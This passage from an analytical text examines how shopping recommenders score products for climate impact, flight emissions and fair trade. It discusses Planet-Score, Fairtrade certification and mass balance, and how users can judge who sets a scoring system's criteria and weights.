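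The council's two statements are compatible, because tracking a country's effect on temperature is a different task from comparing products. A shopper wants to know what difference one more steak makes, and the methane from that steak warms the climate by the same amount whether or not the herd has been growing. So Bon Pote seems to be right on this point. Planet-Score's makers also say that the choice of metric barely affects the overall order of products. If so, they would lose little by giving up the one they chose.

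Bon Pote also objects to the arithmetic. According to Agribalyse, a beef steak has about 30 times the impact of tofu. Bon Pote says Planet-Score puts such figures on a logarithmic scale and then adds or subtracts points. A fixed bonus therefore offsets the most impact for the products that do the most damage. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in impact lowers the score by 50 points (an invented figure). A 20-point bonus then has the same effect as cutting a product's impact by 60%. If tofu has an impact of 1, the bonus offsets 0.6 for tofu and 18 for steak.

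Another complaint is that 7 of the 13 adjustments, including those for packaging and air transport, repeat impacts that Agribalyse already covers. This overlap may be justified if an adjustment corrects a category average for a particular product, but then it should be able to go in either direction. The Green-Score's transport bonus also fails this test, because it never falls below zero.

Planet-Score's makers describe the score as a set of 25 weighted indicators, and deny that it uses bonuses and penalties or that LCA is its main basis. Outsiders can't check these claims because the full formula is secret. The makers told Bon Pote that intellectual property rights protect the pesticide calculation, which can take up to 25 points off a product's score. The director of ITAB, the organic farming institute where the project began, said that his staff couldn't reproduce a score from the published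 method. The makers replied that ITAB never had the algorithms, which may be true, but others still can't check a grade. The Green-Score does much better on the first question of the explanation chain, because anyone can look up its rules and recalculate a grade.

The French government has developed its own method. According to a summary from ADEME (2023), the government's scientific council recommended keeping LCA and correcting it for soil carbon, biodiversity in the field and toxicity. Another group of researchers, CESIAE (2023), wanted to abandon the LCA framework for most farm products, though Bon Pote notes that this group has no institutional standing. ADEME considers that neither private score fully follows the council's advice. The official method, final since 13 May 2026, combines the 16 PEF indicators with credits for hedgerows, permanent grassland, small fields and varied crops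 (ADEME, *Methodology for the food sector*). The credits can account for up to 30% of the score.

These credits change which meat looks best. When the Office français de la biodiversité compared PEF with a 2025 draft of the official method, PEF favoured poultry of any kind, while the draft put organic beef ahead of standard pork and imported chicken, mainly because of the credit for grassland. The agency took no position on whether this was right. A transparent method can also favour grazing cattle if its designers value grassland enough, so Planet-Score's high grades for some beef are not only due to its secret formula. For a user whose main concern is the climate, chicken is still usually the better choice. A recommender that shows climate and biodiversity separately lets users see this, whereas a single grade combines the two using weights chosen by its designers.

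### Flights

Most large travel sites now show an emissions estimate next to each flight, usually from Google's Travel Impact Model. The functional unit is one passenger on one flight. According to The Business Travel Magazine's *Travalyst scales up flight impact model*, the model accounts for the route, the type of aircraft, the cabin class, the number of seats and how full the plane is likely to be. A flight's emissions have to be divided among its passengers, just as a cow's have to be divided between milk and meat. The model divides them by floor space, so a business-class seat gets a larger share than one in economy.

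Since July 2025, Google has instead used the European aviation regulator's label where an airline has one, according to Google's *How emissions are estimated*. That label is based on the airline's own verified data for the route. ICCT's *Flight plans, but greener* reports that on routes in the United States, choosing the least-emitting flight cuts the CO2 from a traveller's ticket by 22% on average and by up to 63%.

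Planes also warm the climate in other ways, mainly through contrails, the ice clouds that form behind them in cold, humid air. In July 2022, Google removed these effects from its estimates. According to experts cited by the BBC, the new figures represented just over half of the real impact. How much is missing depends on the metric. David Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that aviation's total effect was 1.7 times that of its CO2 over 100 years, but about three times under GWP*. GWP* makes cattle look better, but it gives a higher figure for planes because air traffic had been growing. Makers of a recommender that covers both food and travel should use the same metric for both.

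Google Flights has since brought contrails back, as *Contrails are back in Google Flights* describes. They are hard to include because they depend on the weather during the flight, which forecasters can predict a few days ahead at best, while people book weeks or months ahead. The Travel Impact Model Advisory Committee therefore decided to sort flights into risk classes, where a contrail multiplier above 1.0 counts as high risk. Researchers also replaced a single worldwide probability of contrail formation with one that varies by region.

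The regional figures can change how flights rank. Suppose flight A emits 200 kg of CO2 and its contrails add 10%, while flight B emits 180 kg and its contrails add 120%. B is better on CO2 alone, but with contrails A comes to 220 kg and B to 396 kg. Using the same multiplier for every flight would raise all the estimates without changing their order, so it would matter mainly to someone comparing a flight with a train.

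Google made the 2022 change when it controlled the model alone. *The Travel Impact Model Advisory Committee two years on*, published by Travalyst, a non-profit coalition of travel companies, recounts that Google later proposed shared oversight and that rival booking sites adopted the model through the coalition. Google still administers the model, but since 2023 a committee has had to approve updates. According to GreenAir News, its members come from universities, airlines, campaign groups and government agencies, and Google leads it jointly with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation. The committee isn't fully independent of Google, but Google would now find it harder to drop half of the warming from its figures without anyone objecting first.

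### Ranking by the estimate

Some recommenders also use the estimate to decide the order of the list. *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (2025) introduces a dataset of products with carbon footprints and uses it to examine standard algorithms for online shopping. These algorithms often did not account for how green the products were. Longer lists tended to be greener but less accurate. The researchers then reordered the algorithms' output by footprint, which made the recommendations greener while keeping accuracy reasonable. Shops could add this step without retraining their existing systems.

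Most products in a real shop have no published footprint, so the system in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) estimates each product's footprint from related information it retrieves, then uses the estimates to reorder the list of recommendations. A single setting, λ, controls how much the footprint counts. In tests with three recommendation models in three product categories, the system could often reduce the footprint of the recommended items substantially before the quality of the recommendations dropped sharply. The possible reduction depended strongly on the model and the category, so a shop can't simply copy a λ that worked elsewhere.

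These reductions are in estimated footprints, and if the system underestimates a product's emissions, reordering will move that product up the list. The choice of functional unit can also distort the ranking. Suppose one kettle has a footprint of 20 kg and lasts two years, while another has a footprint of 30 kg and lasts ten. A recommender that ranks by footprint per item will suggest the first, although its footprint per year of use is 10 kg and the second's is only 3 kg.

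## Fair trade: a value that cannot be read off the product

Fair trade can't be measured in a laboratory, like the salt in a loaf, or estimated from averages for similar products, like the loaf's carbon footprint. Two bags of coffee can be chemically identical although the farmers who grew one of them earned twice as much, and an average for all coffee would hide the difference a shopper wants to know about. Economists call such a property a credence attribute, meaning that buyers can't check it even after using the product. A recommender that promises fair trade therefore depends on somebody's record of what happened along the supply chain, usually a certificate.

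### What Fairtrade requires

The best-known certificate is the Fairtrade Mark. It belongs to Fairtrade International, an association that several national labelling groups formed in 1997. The mark's criteria cover prices, a premium, how farmers organise and the treatment of hired workers.

*The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) explains the price rule for coffee. The buyer pays the New York market price or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, plus a premium. For ordinary washed Arabica, the paper gives a minimum of $1.40 per pound and a premium of $0.20. The rule works largely as insurance against low prices. When the market price is $1.00, the buyer pays $1.60, or 60 cents more than the market price. When it is $2.00, the buyer pays $2.20, only 20 cents more.

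Producers must decide democratically how to spend the premium, for instance on a school, a clinic or better equipment, and it does not go directly to individual farmers. The rules are now stricter for cocoa cooperatives in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, where Fairtrade International (2026) prescribes how to divide the premium among cash payouts, the cooperative itself, services for members' farms and the wider community.

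Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Standard for Small-scale Producer Organisations* requires that most members of a small farmers' organisation run their farms mainly with their own and their family's labour, and that every member has a vote. Plantations come under separate rules, which are meant to ensure decent wages, the right to join a union, and health and safety, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Standard for Hired Labour* (2014). The wage rule that Dragusanu and colleagues describe, from 2012, is less ambitious, requiring employers to pay at least the regional minimum wage. A minimum wage is one way to specify the value "decent", and a fairly weak one where the legal minimum is very low.

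Fairtrade International's Standards Committee decides on the criteria. FLOCERT, a certification company that became independent of Fairtrade International in 2004, inspects producers and traders and issues certificates, usually for a year at a time. FLOCERT also turns each requirement into the detailed criteria that its auditors check, so it helps specify the criteria. Producers paid nothing for inspections at first, but they have had to pay fees since 2004.

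### Chocolate without Fairtrade cocoa

A certificate doesn't always apply to the contents of the packet. Fairtrade coffee, bananas and flowers stay separate from other goods all the way to the shop. For cocoa, tea, sugar and fruit juice, Fairtrade International's *Traceability in Fairtrade supply chains* describes a looser system called mass balance, under which companies may mix certified and uncertified goods as long as the volumes match.

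Suppose a factory buys 10 tonnes of Fairtrade cocoa and 90 tonnes of ordinary cocoa and tips them into the same silo. It may sell as much chocolate under the Fairtrade Mark as 10 tonnes of cocoa would make, after processing losses. On average, about 10% of the cocoa in each bar will be Fairtrade, whether or not the bar carries the Mark. Companies with several cocoa or sugar factories can balance the volumes across all of them, so the certified beans need never enter the factory that makes the Fairtrade bars.

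Fairtrade International's trader rules, in force until June 2026, limited how far companies could exploit this. Companies had to buy certified goods before selling the equivalent as Fairtrade, and the two had to be of the same kind and quality, so a company couldn't buy cheap Fairtrade beans and sell expensive ones as Fairtrade in their place. Fairtrade International's *Revised Trader Standard and amendment of related requirements* (2026) announces new rules from 1 July, including a stricter option called Identity Preservation.

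Fairtrade defends mass balance on the grounds that factories routinely mix certified and uncertified supplies of these four goods, and that separating them would cost so much that farmers would sell less. The mixing makes no difference to a shopper who wants farmers to earn more, because the company had to buy the same amount on Fairtrade terms. It matters a great deal if she wants to avoid eating cocoa that children may have harvested, since the beans in her bar may come from farms that Fairtrade's auditors never visit. A recommender can therefore state that a purchase supports Fairtrade farmers, but not that those farmers grew the cocoa in the bar. It could also use the small arrow that companies must print next to the Mark on such products, which directs buyers to details on the back.

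Under the same trader rules, a Fairtrade food with several ingredients had to use the Fairtrade version of every ingredient for which one was available, and at least 20% of its total content had to be Fairtrade. The rules give the example of an ice cream with 20% Fairtrade sugar, 10% Fairtrade cocoa, 2% Fairtrade vanilla and 9% cookies that are half Fairtrade, for a total of 36.5% Fairtrade content. An app that records only whether a product carries the Mark will treat this ice cream the same as a bag of coffee that is 100% Fairtrade.

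### A rival label

The Rainforest Alliance certifies many of the same crops as Fairtrade but doesn't guarantee a minimum price. Its 2020 standard instead requires buyers to pay farmers a cash sum on top of the market price. If the coffee price halves, the minimum price protects a farmer's Fairtrade sales, while a farmer selling under the Rainforest Alliance label gets half the old price plus the extra payment. The difference between the two labels shrinks when prices are high.

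Fairtrade and the Rainforest Alliance also differ over mixing certified and uncertified products. The Rainforest Alliance's *Traceability Annex* allows mass balance for hazelnuts, cashews, almonds, coconut oil and flowers, which Fairtrade requires traders to keep separate. For cocoa, however, the Rainforest Alliance requires the physical origin of the beans to match the origin on the certificate, so a company can't use certified beans from one country to cover uncertified beans from another. This is stricter than Fairtrade's requirement that the beans be of the same kind and quality.

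A recommender that gives both labels the same "ethically sourced" badge hides these differences. They matter to a shopper who cares mainly about farmers' income in bad years, because only one of the labels addresses that directly. According to a description on the food-policy platform TABLE, one British app rates over 250,000 supermarket products and has a single badge for "responsible sourcing", with Fairtrade as an example of what counts.

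### Who gains from certification

Even a label with the right criteria may not change producers' incomes. The effect is hard to measure because producers choose whether to apply. If certified farmers are richer, that may be because well-run cooperatives are better at getting certified.

Dragusanu and colleagues matched certification lists with records of 329 Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014. They compared each mill's results over time, so that lasting differences between mills would not distort the estimates. They then used fair trade's minimum price as a test. If certification itself helps, certified mills should do better mainly when the market price falls below the minimum. The results fit this pattern, with certified mills getting higher prices and earning more when the minimum was in force.

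The effect was much smaller than the price rule would suggest. For every cent the Fairtrade price exceeded the ordinary price, certified mills received only 0.11 cents more on average. Dragusanu and colleagues infer that mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade. They sold the rest at ordinary prices because there was too little demand for Fairtrade coffee.

To see who benefited, the study used household surveys from 2001 to 2009 to compare incomes across cantons (districts) that differed in the share of coffee exports supplied by certified mills. The table shows the estimated effect of moving from no certified exports to the average share.

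| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Effect on average income |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled growers, mostly farm owners | 33% | +2.2% |
| Pickers and other unskilled workers | 61% | None detected |
| Intermediaries and their employees | 6% | −2.6% |

The figure for owners covers all owners in the canton, including those who sold nothing to a certified mill, so it isn't the gain to a typical Fairtrade farmer. Intermediaries earned about 40% more than owners, and certification narrowed that gap. But the largest and poorest group gained nothing measurable. School enrolment didn't rise either, although Costa Rican cooperatives often spend the premium on schools and scholarships. Intermediaries' children became 7.3 percentage points less likely to attend high school. These are short-run effects, and the study can't rule out slower benefits, such as more stable relationships with buyers.

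NBER's *Fair Trade Certification Lifts Incomes of Coffee Communities* (2018) summarises an earlier draft of the paper and reports gains for growers, coffee workers and their neighbours. The published version finds no benefit for unskilled workers or for neighbours outside the coffee trade. Anyone who justifies a fair-trade score with the 2018 summary is therefore using a result that the researchers have since revised.

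Smaller studies that Dragusanu and colleagues review mostly agree that hired workers gain little from certification. In Oaxaca, Mexico, Jaffee compared 26 certified farms with 25 conventional ones. The certified farmers received a 130% higher price for their coffee but paid their workers only 7% more. Valkila and Nygren interviewed 94 farm owners and 64 hired workers from 11 Nicaraguan cooperatives and found that the workers still got the minimum wage. Cramer and colleagues found no wage advantage for workers in Uganda or Ethiopia. One reason may be that auditors would find it hard to check what hundreds of smallholders pay their pickers.

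The Mark is therefore a reasonable proxy for one part of fairness, a better deal for farm owners when prices are low. But many shoppers are probably thinking of the people who pick the crop, and the Mark is a poor proxy for how they are treated.

### Apps built on certificates

A 2017 study by Hansson examined how three Swedish apps built an idea of ethics into their functions and so told people which choices were ethical. Karpati and colleagues took several of their examples of ethical agendas from this study and concluded that the apps' makers had chosen their methods arbitrarily, mixing expert advice with whatever product information was available, such as labels and barcodes.

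Sörum and Fuentes describe the same apps in more detail in *Materialiserad moral*. Shopgun scanned barcodes and combined advice from environmental groups, consumer organisations and public agencies into a pie chart, with green for "buy", yellow for "be careful" and red for "avoid". Users could change how much each piece of advice counted and could choose to see only advice on the environment, ethics or health, but the advisers still decided what was ethical. Green Guide mostly gave environmental tips and awarded points to users who promised to follow them, whether or not they kept the promise.

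The Fairtrade app, launched in 2012 by the label's Swedish organisation, relied on a single certificate. It scanned barcodes and showed a map of nearby cafés that served Fairtrade products. Users could extend the map. Sörum and Fuentes point out that it left out every café that didn't serve these products. A café that paid its coffee growers generously but bought no certified beans would have been missing from the map, as would one that paid them badly.

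In *Digital tools to guide choice towards more sustainable consumption*, Kleine and Santarius (2026) list editing, signposting and recommending among the ways to influence choices. They think researchers have paid too little attention to whether digital assistants edit choices legitimately. The Fairtrade map is a good example of editing, although its name at least made the criterion obvious.

An alternative is to give recommenders the records behind the certificates. *Beyond Open Government* (Luna-Reyes, Pardo and colleagues, 2012) proposed this after examining two popular shopping tools, the American GoodGuide and the German Barcoo. GoodGuide scored products from 1 to 10 on health, environmental and social performance, using over 1,000 sources, but its scoring method was unclear. Both tools relied on manual data collection and human judgement, and neither could trace its information to the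 individual product.

The proposed system, I-Choose, had three parts and was being developed for coffee traded between Mexico, the United States and Canada. Companies along the supply chain would record information in a common format, with an emphasis on certification. App developers would get a standard interface for retrieving it. A body of producers, traders, consumers and regulators would maintain the standards and stop the largest companies from dictating them.

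With such data, an app could show which criteria a certifier had checked instead of just a logo. This would help because, as Luna-Reyes and colleagues note, labels that look alike to shoppers can rest on very different criteria. But I-Choose could not supply information that nobody had collected, such as pickers' earnings if no auditor had asked about them. It also could not trace a chocolate bar to a farm once a factory had mixed the beans.

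### What "not certified" should mean

Most products have no fair-trade certificate, and a recommender that ranks a whole shop has to put them somewhere. The certificate could be missing for several reasons:

| Why there is no certificate | What a recommender can infer |
|---|---|
| Fairtrade has no standard for the product or doesn't cover the country | Nothing |
| The producers never applied, or couldn't afford to | Very little |
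| Certified producers sold this batch as ordinary goods | The producers passed an audit, but this buyer didn't have to pay the minimum price or premium |
| The product has another label | Depends on that label's criteria |
| The producers failed an audit or lost their certificate | Some evidence against them, depending on the reason |

The first reason is that FLOCERT, as its *Fairtrade Assurance* explains, can certify only products that are covered by Fairtrade's standards and price tables and come from countries and types of organisation within its scope. For example, Swedish carrots can't get the Mark, however well the farm treats its workers.

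Cost is a serious obstacle for small groups. FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Certification Fees* (2026) sets a one-off application fee of €612 and an annual fee of €1,629 for a farmers' organisation with fewer than 100 members, or €2,232 for one with 101 to 500. A group of 50 therefore pays about €45 per member in its first year, and a group of 500 less than €6. If the 50 farmers grow 40,000 pounds of coffee and, like the Costa Rican mills, sell 11% of it as Fairtrade, their premium at 20 cents a pound is $880, roughly half the annual fee. Unless the market price falls well below the Fairtrade minimum, they are better off without the certificate.

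The Costa Rican interviews also give little reason to equate "uncertified" with "unfair". Managers of certified cooperatives said producers often turned to Fairtrade because they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. Cooperatives were less likely to join if they expected high prices or earned money from selling pesticides that Fairtrade bans. Pesticide use may be relevant to a green recommender, but none of these reasons has much to do with how anyone treats pickers. If only 11% of eligible coffee carried the label, much of the unlabelled coffee in shops may also come from certified farms.

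How the makers treat a missing certificate can change the ranking. Suppose a recommender awards up to 80 points for how well a coffee suits the user and up to 20 for fairness. A certified coffee gets 60 for suitability and 20 for fairness, a total of 80. An uncertified coffee gets 65 for suitability. If the makers treat "not certified" as unfair, it gets no points for fairness and ranks below the certified coffee. If they treat its fairness as unknown, leave that criterion out and rescale the 65 out of 80 to a score out of 100, it gets about 81 and ranks first.

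Neither rule is satisfactory. The first penalises the group of 50 farmers for being small. Under the second, a company with something to hide does better by never applying for an audit than by failing one. A more sensible rule would leave fairness out of the score only where certification is impossible, and otherwise show "no information" next to products and let users decide whether to see them. Giving every unknown product half the points would assume, without evidence, that uncertified producers are about halfway to being fair.

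App makers could avoid much of the difficulty by promising less. To promise "fair" coffee, they have to judge whether each bag in the shop is fair. If they promise coffee "bought on Fairtrade terms" instead, an uncertified bag doesn't qualify, and leaving it out implies nothing about the people who grew it. Users who care most about the pickers would also be more likely to notice that this isn't quite the promise they were looking for.

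## Who says the criteria are right, and why believe them

The claimant is the person or body that says the criteria are the right ones. For a shop that promises coffee "bought on Fairtrade terms", the claimant is Fairtrade International, which decides what those terms are. For an app that promises "healthy" food, it may be a public agency, a hired dietitian or the app's own founders. Under the explanation chain, makers should name their claimant and give users grounds for trust. Karpati and colleagues want the names of actual people. They ask who worked out Yuka's formula, which weights nutrition, additives and organic status at 60%, 30% and 10%, and whether those people are qualified.

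### Facts and weights

Researchers have used trials to answer the factual question of whether salt raises blood pressure. How heavily a health score should weight salt relative to additives is only partly a factual question. The evidence would determine the weights if researchers knew how much disease each ingredient causes and users cared only about the total amount of disease.

Two toxicologists can disagree about a health score without either making a scientific mistake. They might agree that an emulsifier has a 5% chance of being harmful but disagree about whether to mark down bread that contains it, because one wants to avoid every unnecessary risk and the other doesn't want to scare people away from cheap wholemeal bread. They might also disagree about whether a stroke at 80 is worse than years of stomach trouble from the age of 30, or whether the score should serve the average shopper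 or those most at risk.

Experts can therefore settle at most the factual question. A dietitian has probably thought more carefully than most people about how to weight the criteria, but her degree doesn't entitle her to choose the weights for everyone. An app that advertises a score "developed by nutritionists" may have excellent evidence on salt and still not tell users who set the weights or why.

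### Six possible claimants

| Claimant | Source of authority | What is missing | Risk when deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Knows the data and the software | Training in nutrition or ecology; a mandate | Picks criteria that are easy to program or good for business |
| Public agency | Legal mandate; staff scientists; a government that voters can remove | Speed; distance from politics and lobbying | Everyone is stuck with an outdated or watered-down definition |
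| Scientific committee | Knows the evidence; members criticise each other | A mandate to make value choices | Value choices pass for scientific findings |
| Private certifier | Experience of inspecting producers | Financial independence from those producers | Criteria drift towards what producers will accept and auditors can check |
| Panel of affected people | Know what the criteria do to their lives | Technical knowledge; often a representative membership | Factual errors; the most confident members dominate |
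| User | Right to make her own choices | Time and information; authority over what happens to others | Follows hunches; overlooks people she never meets |

Several parties are responsible for most real criteria. For example, governments told the scientists who revised Nutri-Score to keep scoring food per 100 g, so anyone who objects to that rule has reason to question the governments as well as the scientists.

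The authority of one set of criteria also doesn't automatically extend to another. Karpati and colleagues point out that expert groups debated Nutri-Score for nearly a decade and the French authorities approved it, while Yuka's own method never faced such scrutiny. An app that builds on Nutri-Score can cite this history only for that part of its formula, not for the additives it penalises or the weights that combine the parts.

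Certifiers have a conflict of interest because the producers they inspect pay them and could switch to a more lenient rival. But a label that every producer gets is worth little to any of them, so certifiers also have a reason to be strict. Which incentive is stronger presumably depends on whether buyers can tell strict labels from lenient ones. EU law now regulates the schemes behind sustainability labels.

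Users have the best claim to decide about their own health. They have a weaker claim to set fair trade criteria, which mainly affect growers and pickers. If Costa Rican coffee pickers had helped to write the Fairtrade criteria, they would probably have asked for a rule that raised their wages, which shoppers might not have thought of.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Few users can check the science behind a health score, so they have to judge the people who vouch for it. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded in the 1980s that a lay person's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. He concedes that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a belief, but thinks she may have reasons of her own to believe that the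 expert's are good. He lists five kinds of evidence for choosing between rival experts:

1. the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", including academic degrees and other credentials
4. evidence of interests and biases
5. track records

Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments because they can't tell whether many of an expert's statements are true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. A claim about how an emulsifier affects gut bacteria is esoteric for most shoppers. They can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can create the same impression.

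Agreement is more complicated than counting heads. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, which says how far new evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis H. If the evidence is that expert X believes H, its strength is the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert, X, has an 80% chance of believing that an emulsifier harms the gut if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is 4, so a novice who was 50% confident that the emulsifier is harmful should become 80% confident on learning that X believes it. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this ratio by the chance that Y would agree with X if X were right, divided by the chance that Y would agree if X were wrong. The result depends on how Y came to agree.

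| How Y came to agree | Chance of agreeing when X is right | Chance of agreeing when X is wrong | Combined ratio | Novice's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a separate study | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| Heard X's reasons and looked for flaws | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Follows X regardless | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |

Followers add no evidence, however many there are. This is true even if Y doesn't always follow X. If Y agrees with X in 40% of cases, whether X is right or wrong, the ratio stays at 4. Ten apps that copy the same score from the same database therefore don't count as ten separate endorsements of it, and a few experts who worked independently can outweigh a much larger group who didn't.

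Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, but it doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may have paid for studies of their more promising drugs.

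Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for whether to trust an expert. A novice can't predict an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Nutrition rarely offers such a test. The benefits of eating less salt appear over decades and as averages across many people, so a user who avoids a heart attack can't tell whether the app helped.

The same five kinds of evidence look quite different for a typical nutrition committee and a typical app company:

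| Evidence | Nutrition committee | App company |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Long reports that critics answer in journals | A help page, perhaps with references |
| Agreement | Members examine each other's reasoning, but rely on many of the same studies | Similar apps may use the same data and the same public score |
| Credentials | Usually public, as is the body that appointed them | Perhaps one nutritionist, who may not have chosen the weights |
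| Interests | Some members' industry funding; attachment to their own earlier work | Subscriptions or advertising; a need for simple, striking verdicts |
| Track record | Past advice, including advice they later withdrew | Accuracy of product data, which users can compare with the packet |

The committee does better on most counts, though mainly as a guide to facts. The company's track record is easier to check, but it only shows how carefully the company copies labels. Someone who compares twenty scans with twenty packets and finds no errors still doesn't know whether additives deserve 30% of the score.

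Goldman's five kinds of evidence for deciding which experts to trust don't help much with judging how criteria should be weighted. He defines experts as people who hold many more true beliefs about a subject than most others do and can use them to answer new questions. But if two committees weight an additive differently because one tolerates more risk, no observation will show which was right.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

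Goldman is mainly concerned with whether an expert is likely to be right. Users also need to know whether a company means well and keeps its word, which is the subject of a model by Roger Mayer and colleagues from research on organisations. Hulstijn, Tchappi and colleagues (2023) apply it in *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems*, where their test case is a system that suggests recipes and explains its suggestions. Trust in this tradition is a willingness to take a risk in dealing with someone without extra guarantees or control over what they do. It depends partly on how trusting a person is in general, and partly on three qualities she sees in the other party:

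- Ability: can they do the task?
- Benevolence: do they want to do her good?
- Integrity: do they follow a set of principles?

A nutrition committee is usually strongest on ability. Its members may also be benevolent, but towards the population as a whole, so their advice can be wrong for someone with an unusual illness. Users can judge the committee's integrity by whether members declare their interests and publish their disagreements.

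An app's founders may be honest and sincerely want people to eat better, but still lack the ability to choose good criteria. Of these qualities, honesty is probably the easiest for outsiders to test. If the company publishes its formula, a journalist can recalculate the scores of a few hundred products and check whether any advertiser's products scored higher than the formula allows.

In the model, good results increase trust and bad results reduce it. Hulstijn and colleagues use the example of a coffee machine, which people trust because it gave them coffee last time. With a health app, users notice a fast scan and a yoghurt that tastes good. Their trust may grow with every purchase, although neither result shows whether the criteria are right.

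Hulstijn and colleagues also distinguish trust in a machine from trust in the organisations that developed and run it. For a recommender that promises health, sustainability or fair trade, trust in the organisation matters more, because a scanner can work flawlessly and still apply a bad formula. Hulstijn and colleagues treat transparency as a property that designers can build and test, and trust as an attitude of the user. A company could therefore explain its formula perfectly and still lose users' trust, and it should lose that trust if the formula is arbitrary.

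### Who vouches for the voucher?

Much of the evidence about an expert comes from other experts. The app company cites its dietitian, who cites her degree. The university that awarded it cites its accreditation, and the accrediting body cites government recognition. At every step, a sceptical user can ask why she should believe the source.

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's criteria can't stop this regress. He accepts that the criteria are good and that people use them. But he thinks people can use them only to extend trust from sources they believe to new ones, so the criteria work well only for people who already trust the right sources.

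Levy's argument is most persuasive on agreement between experts. Goldman's calculation requires a novice to know how independent the experts are. Levy replies that scientists always depend on each other. Co-authors typically can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist who has never studied evolution closely accepts the theory partly on trust. Much of this dependence is healthy, and only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much. People who deny climate change exploit this by admitting that most climate scientists disagree with them and attributing the scientists' agreement to groupthink. A critic of official dietary advice can say the same about nutritionists, and a shopper couldn't refute it with Goldman's list.

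Citation counts don't solve the problem, because researchers may ignore a dissenter for being wrong or for being an outsider. Public debates don't solve it either. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skills.

Suppose one user trusts her doctor, who respects the nutrition committee. Another trusts a wellness influencer, who recommends a rival app and says the food industry has bought the committee. Both have considered credentials, interests and agreement, yet they trust opposite sides. Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem and promote better trust instead.

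Levy seems to be right that a list of qualifications won't persuade someone who distrusts the institutions that awarded them. But the regress is less serious for an app's users than for a novice who meets two strangers with opposite views, because some of the app's claims can be checked with little expertise. Users can compare the app's data with the packet, and journalists can recalculate scores. These checks can expose a careless or dishonest company, though they don't prove that the criteria are good. Levy himself accepts that people's ordinary caution filters out some unreliable sources.

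Appealing to further experts can't justify a system's weights, because no expert knows the correct penalty for an additive. But someone may have the right to choose it. A government can claim that right because it was elected, and a user because it is her own body. A company has no comparable right to choose for others. The most it can honestly say is that it chose its weights for certain reasons, and that users who disagree should change them or use another system.

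### Letting users set the weights

Asikis, Klinglmayr and colleagues (2021), in *How value-sensitive design can empower sustainable consumption*, built an app that lets users change the criteria. The app locates shoppers as they walk through a supermarket and rates nearby products from 0 to 10. The ratings depend on 25 preferences, of which 13 concern health, 6 social issues, 3 the environment and 3 quality. Users set each preference on a slider from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral.

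For each preference, the product has an index that is positive if it supports the preference and negative if it opposes it. The app calculates

rating = sum of (index × offset) / sum of the offsets, ignoring minus signs,

where the offset is the slider's distance from 5, and then converts the result to the 0–10 scale. Take a bar of dark chocolate with an index of 0.5 for low sugar and −1 for fair trade because it has no certificate (the figures are invented, and the scale is assumed to run evenly from −1 to 1). One shopper sets low sugar to 9 and fair trade to 6, so her offsets are 4 and 1. The formula gives (0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.2, which becomes a rating of 6. Another shopper swaps the two settings and sees a rating of 1.5.

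Asikis and colleagues tested the app from May to November 2018 with 323 customers of an Estonian retailer and 69 of an Austrian one. Participants received €10 per shopping visit, up to €100. The main analysis covered the 148 Estonian and 30 Austrian participants who had seen products' ratings before buying them. The researchers matched them with 532 Estonian and 59 Austrian customers who had similar shopping habits but didn't use the app, and used past purchases to predict what the participants would have spent without it.

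Participants in Estonia spent 36.7% more than predicted on products rated above 5, and those in Austria spent 41% more. Participants also bought more products that were new to them. Better-rated products tended to cost slightly more, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.19 between rating and price.

This evidence is unusually realistic because people spent their own money in real shops. But the participants had volunteered, and the analysis left out more than half of them. The payments could also have brought participants to the shop more often, which would raise their spending on highly rated products even if the mix in their baskets stayed the same. The matched customers, who weren't in the trial, presumably had no such incentive.

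Asikis and colleagues call purchases rated above 5 "sustainable", although the ratings depend on each user's weights. Someone who cares only about fat and gluten content can make "sustainable" purchases with a large carbon footprint. Setting a slider below 5 reverses a preference, so a user who sets recyclability to 0 and leaves the rest at 5 will see the least recyclable products at the top. Most participants gave the environment a high weight, so such cases were probably rare in the trials. Still, the results show that people bought more of what matched their stated preferences, but don't measure how much the environment benefited.

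User-set weights don't remove the need for a claimant, because somebody still has to supply the indices. Asikis and colleagues drew on the environmental groups WWF and Greenpeace, consumer organisations, EU reports and a public event at which volunteers extracted company information from Wikipedia. The result was over 600 rules for assigning characteristics to products, and 795 associations that link 15,472 products to the preferences. One small decision in such a system can matter more than a slider. If the experts treat the uncertified chocolate as neutral on fair trade, with an index of 0 instead of −1, its ratings change as follows:

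| Shopper's settings | Index of −1 | Index of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low sugar 9, fair trade 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Low sugar 6, fair trade 9 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

For the shopper who cares most about fair trade, the bar goes from having one of the worst ratings to counting as a "sustainable" purchase, even though she has changed nothing in the app.

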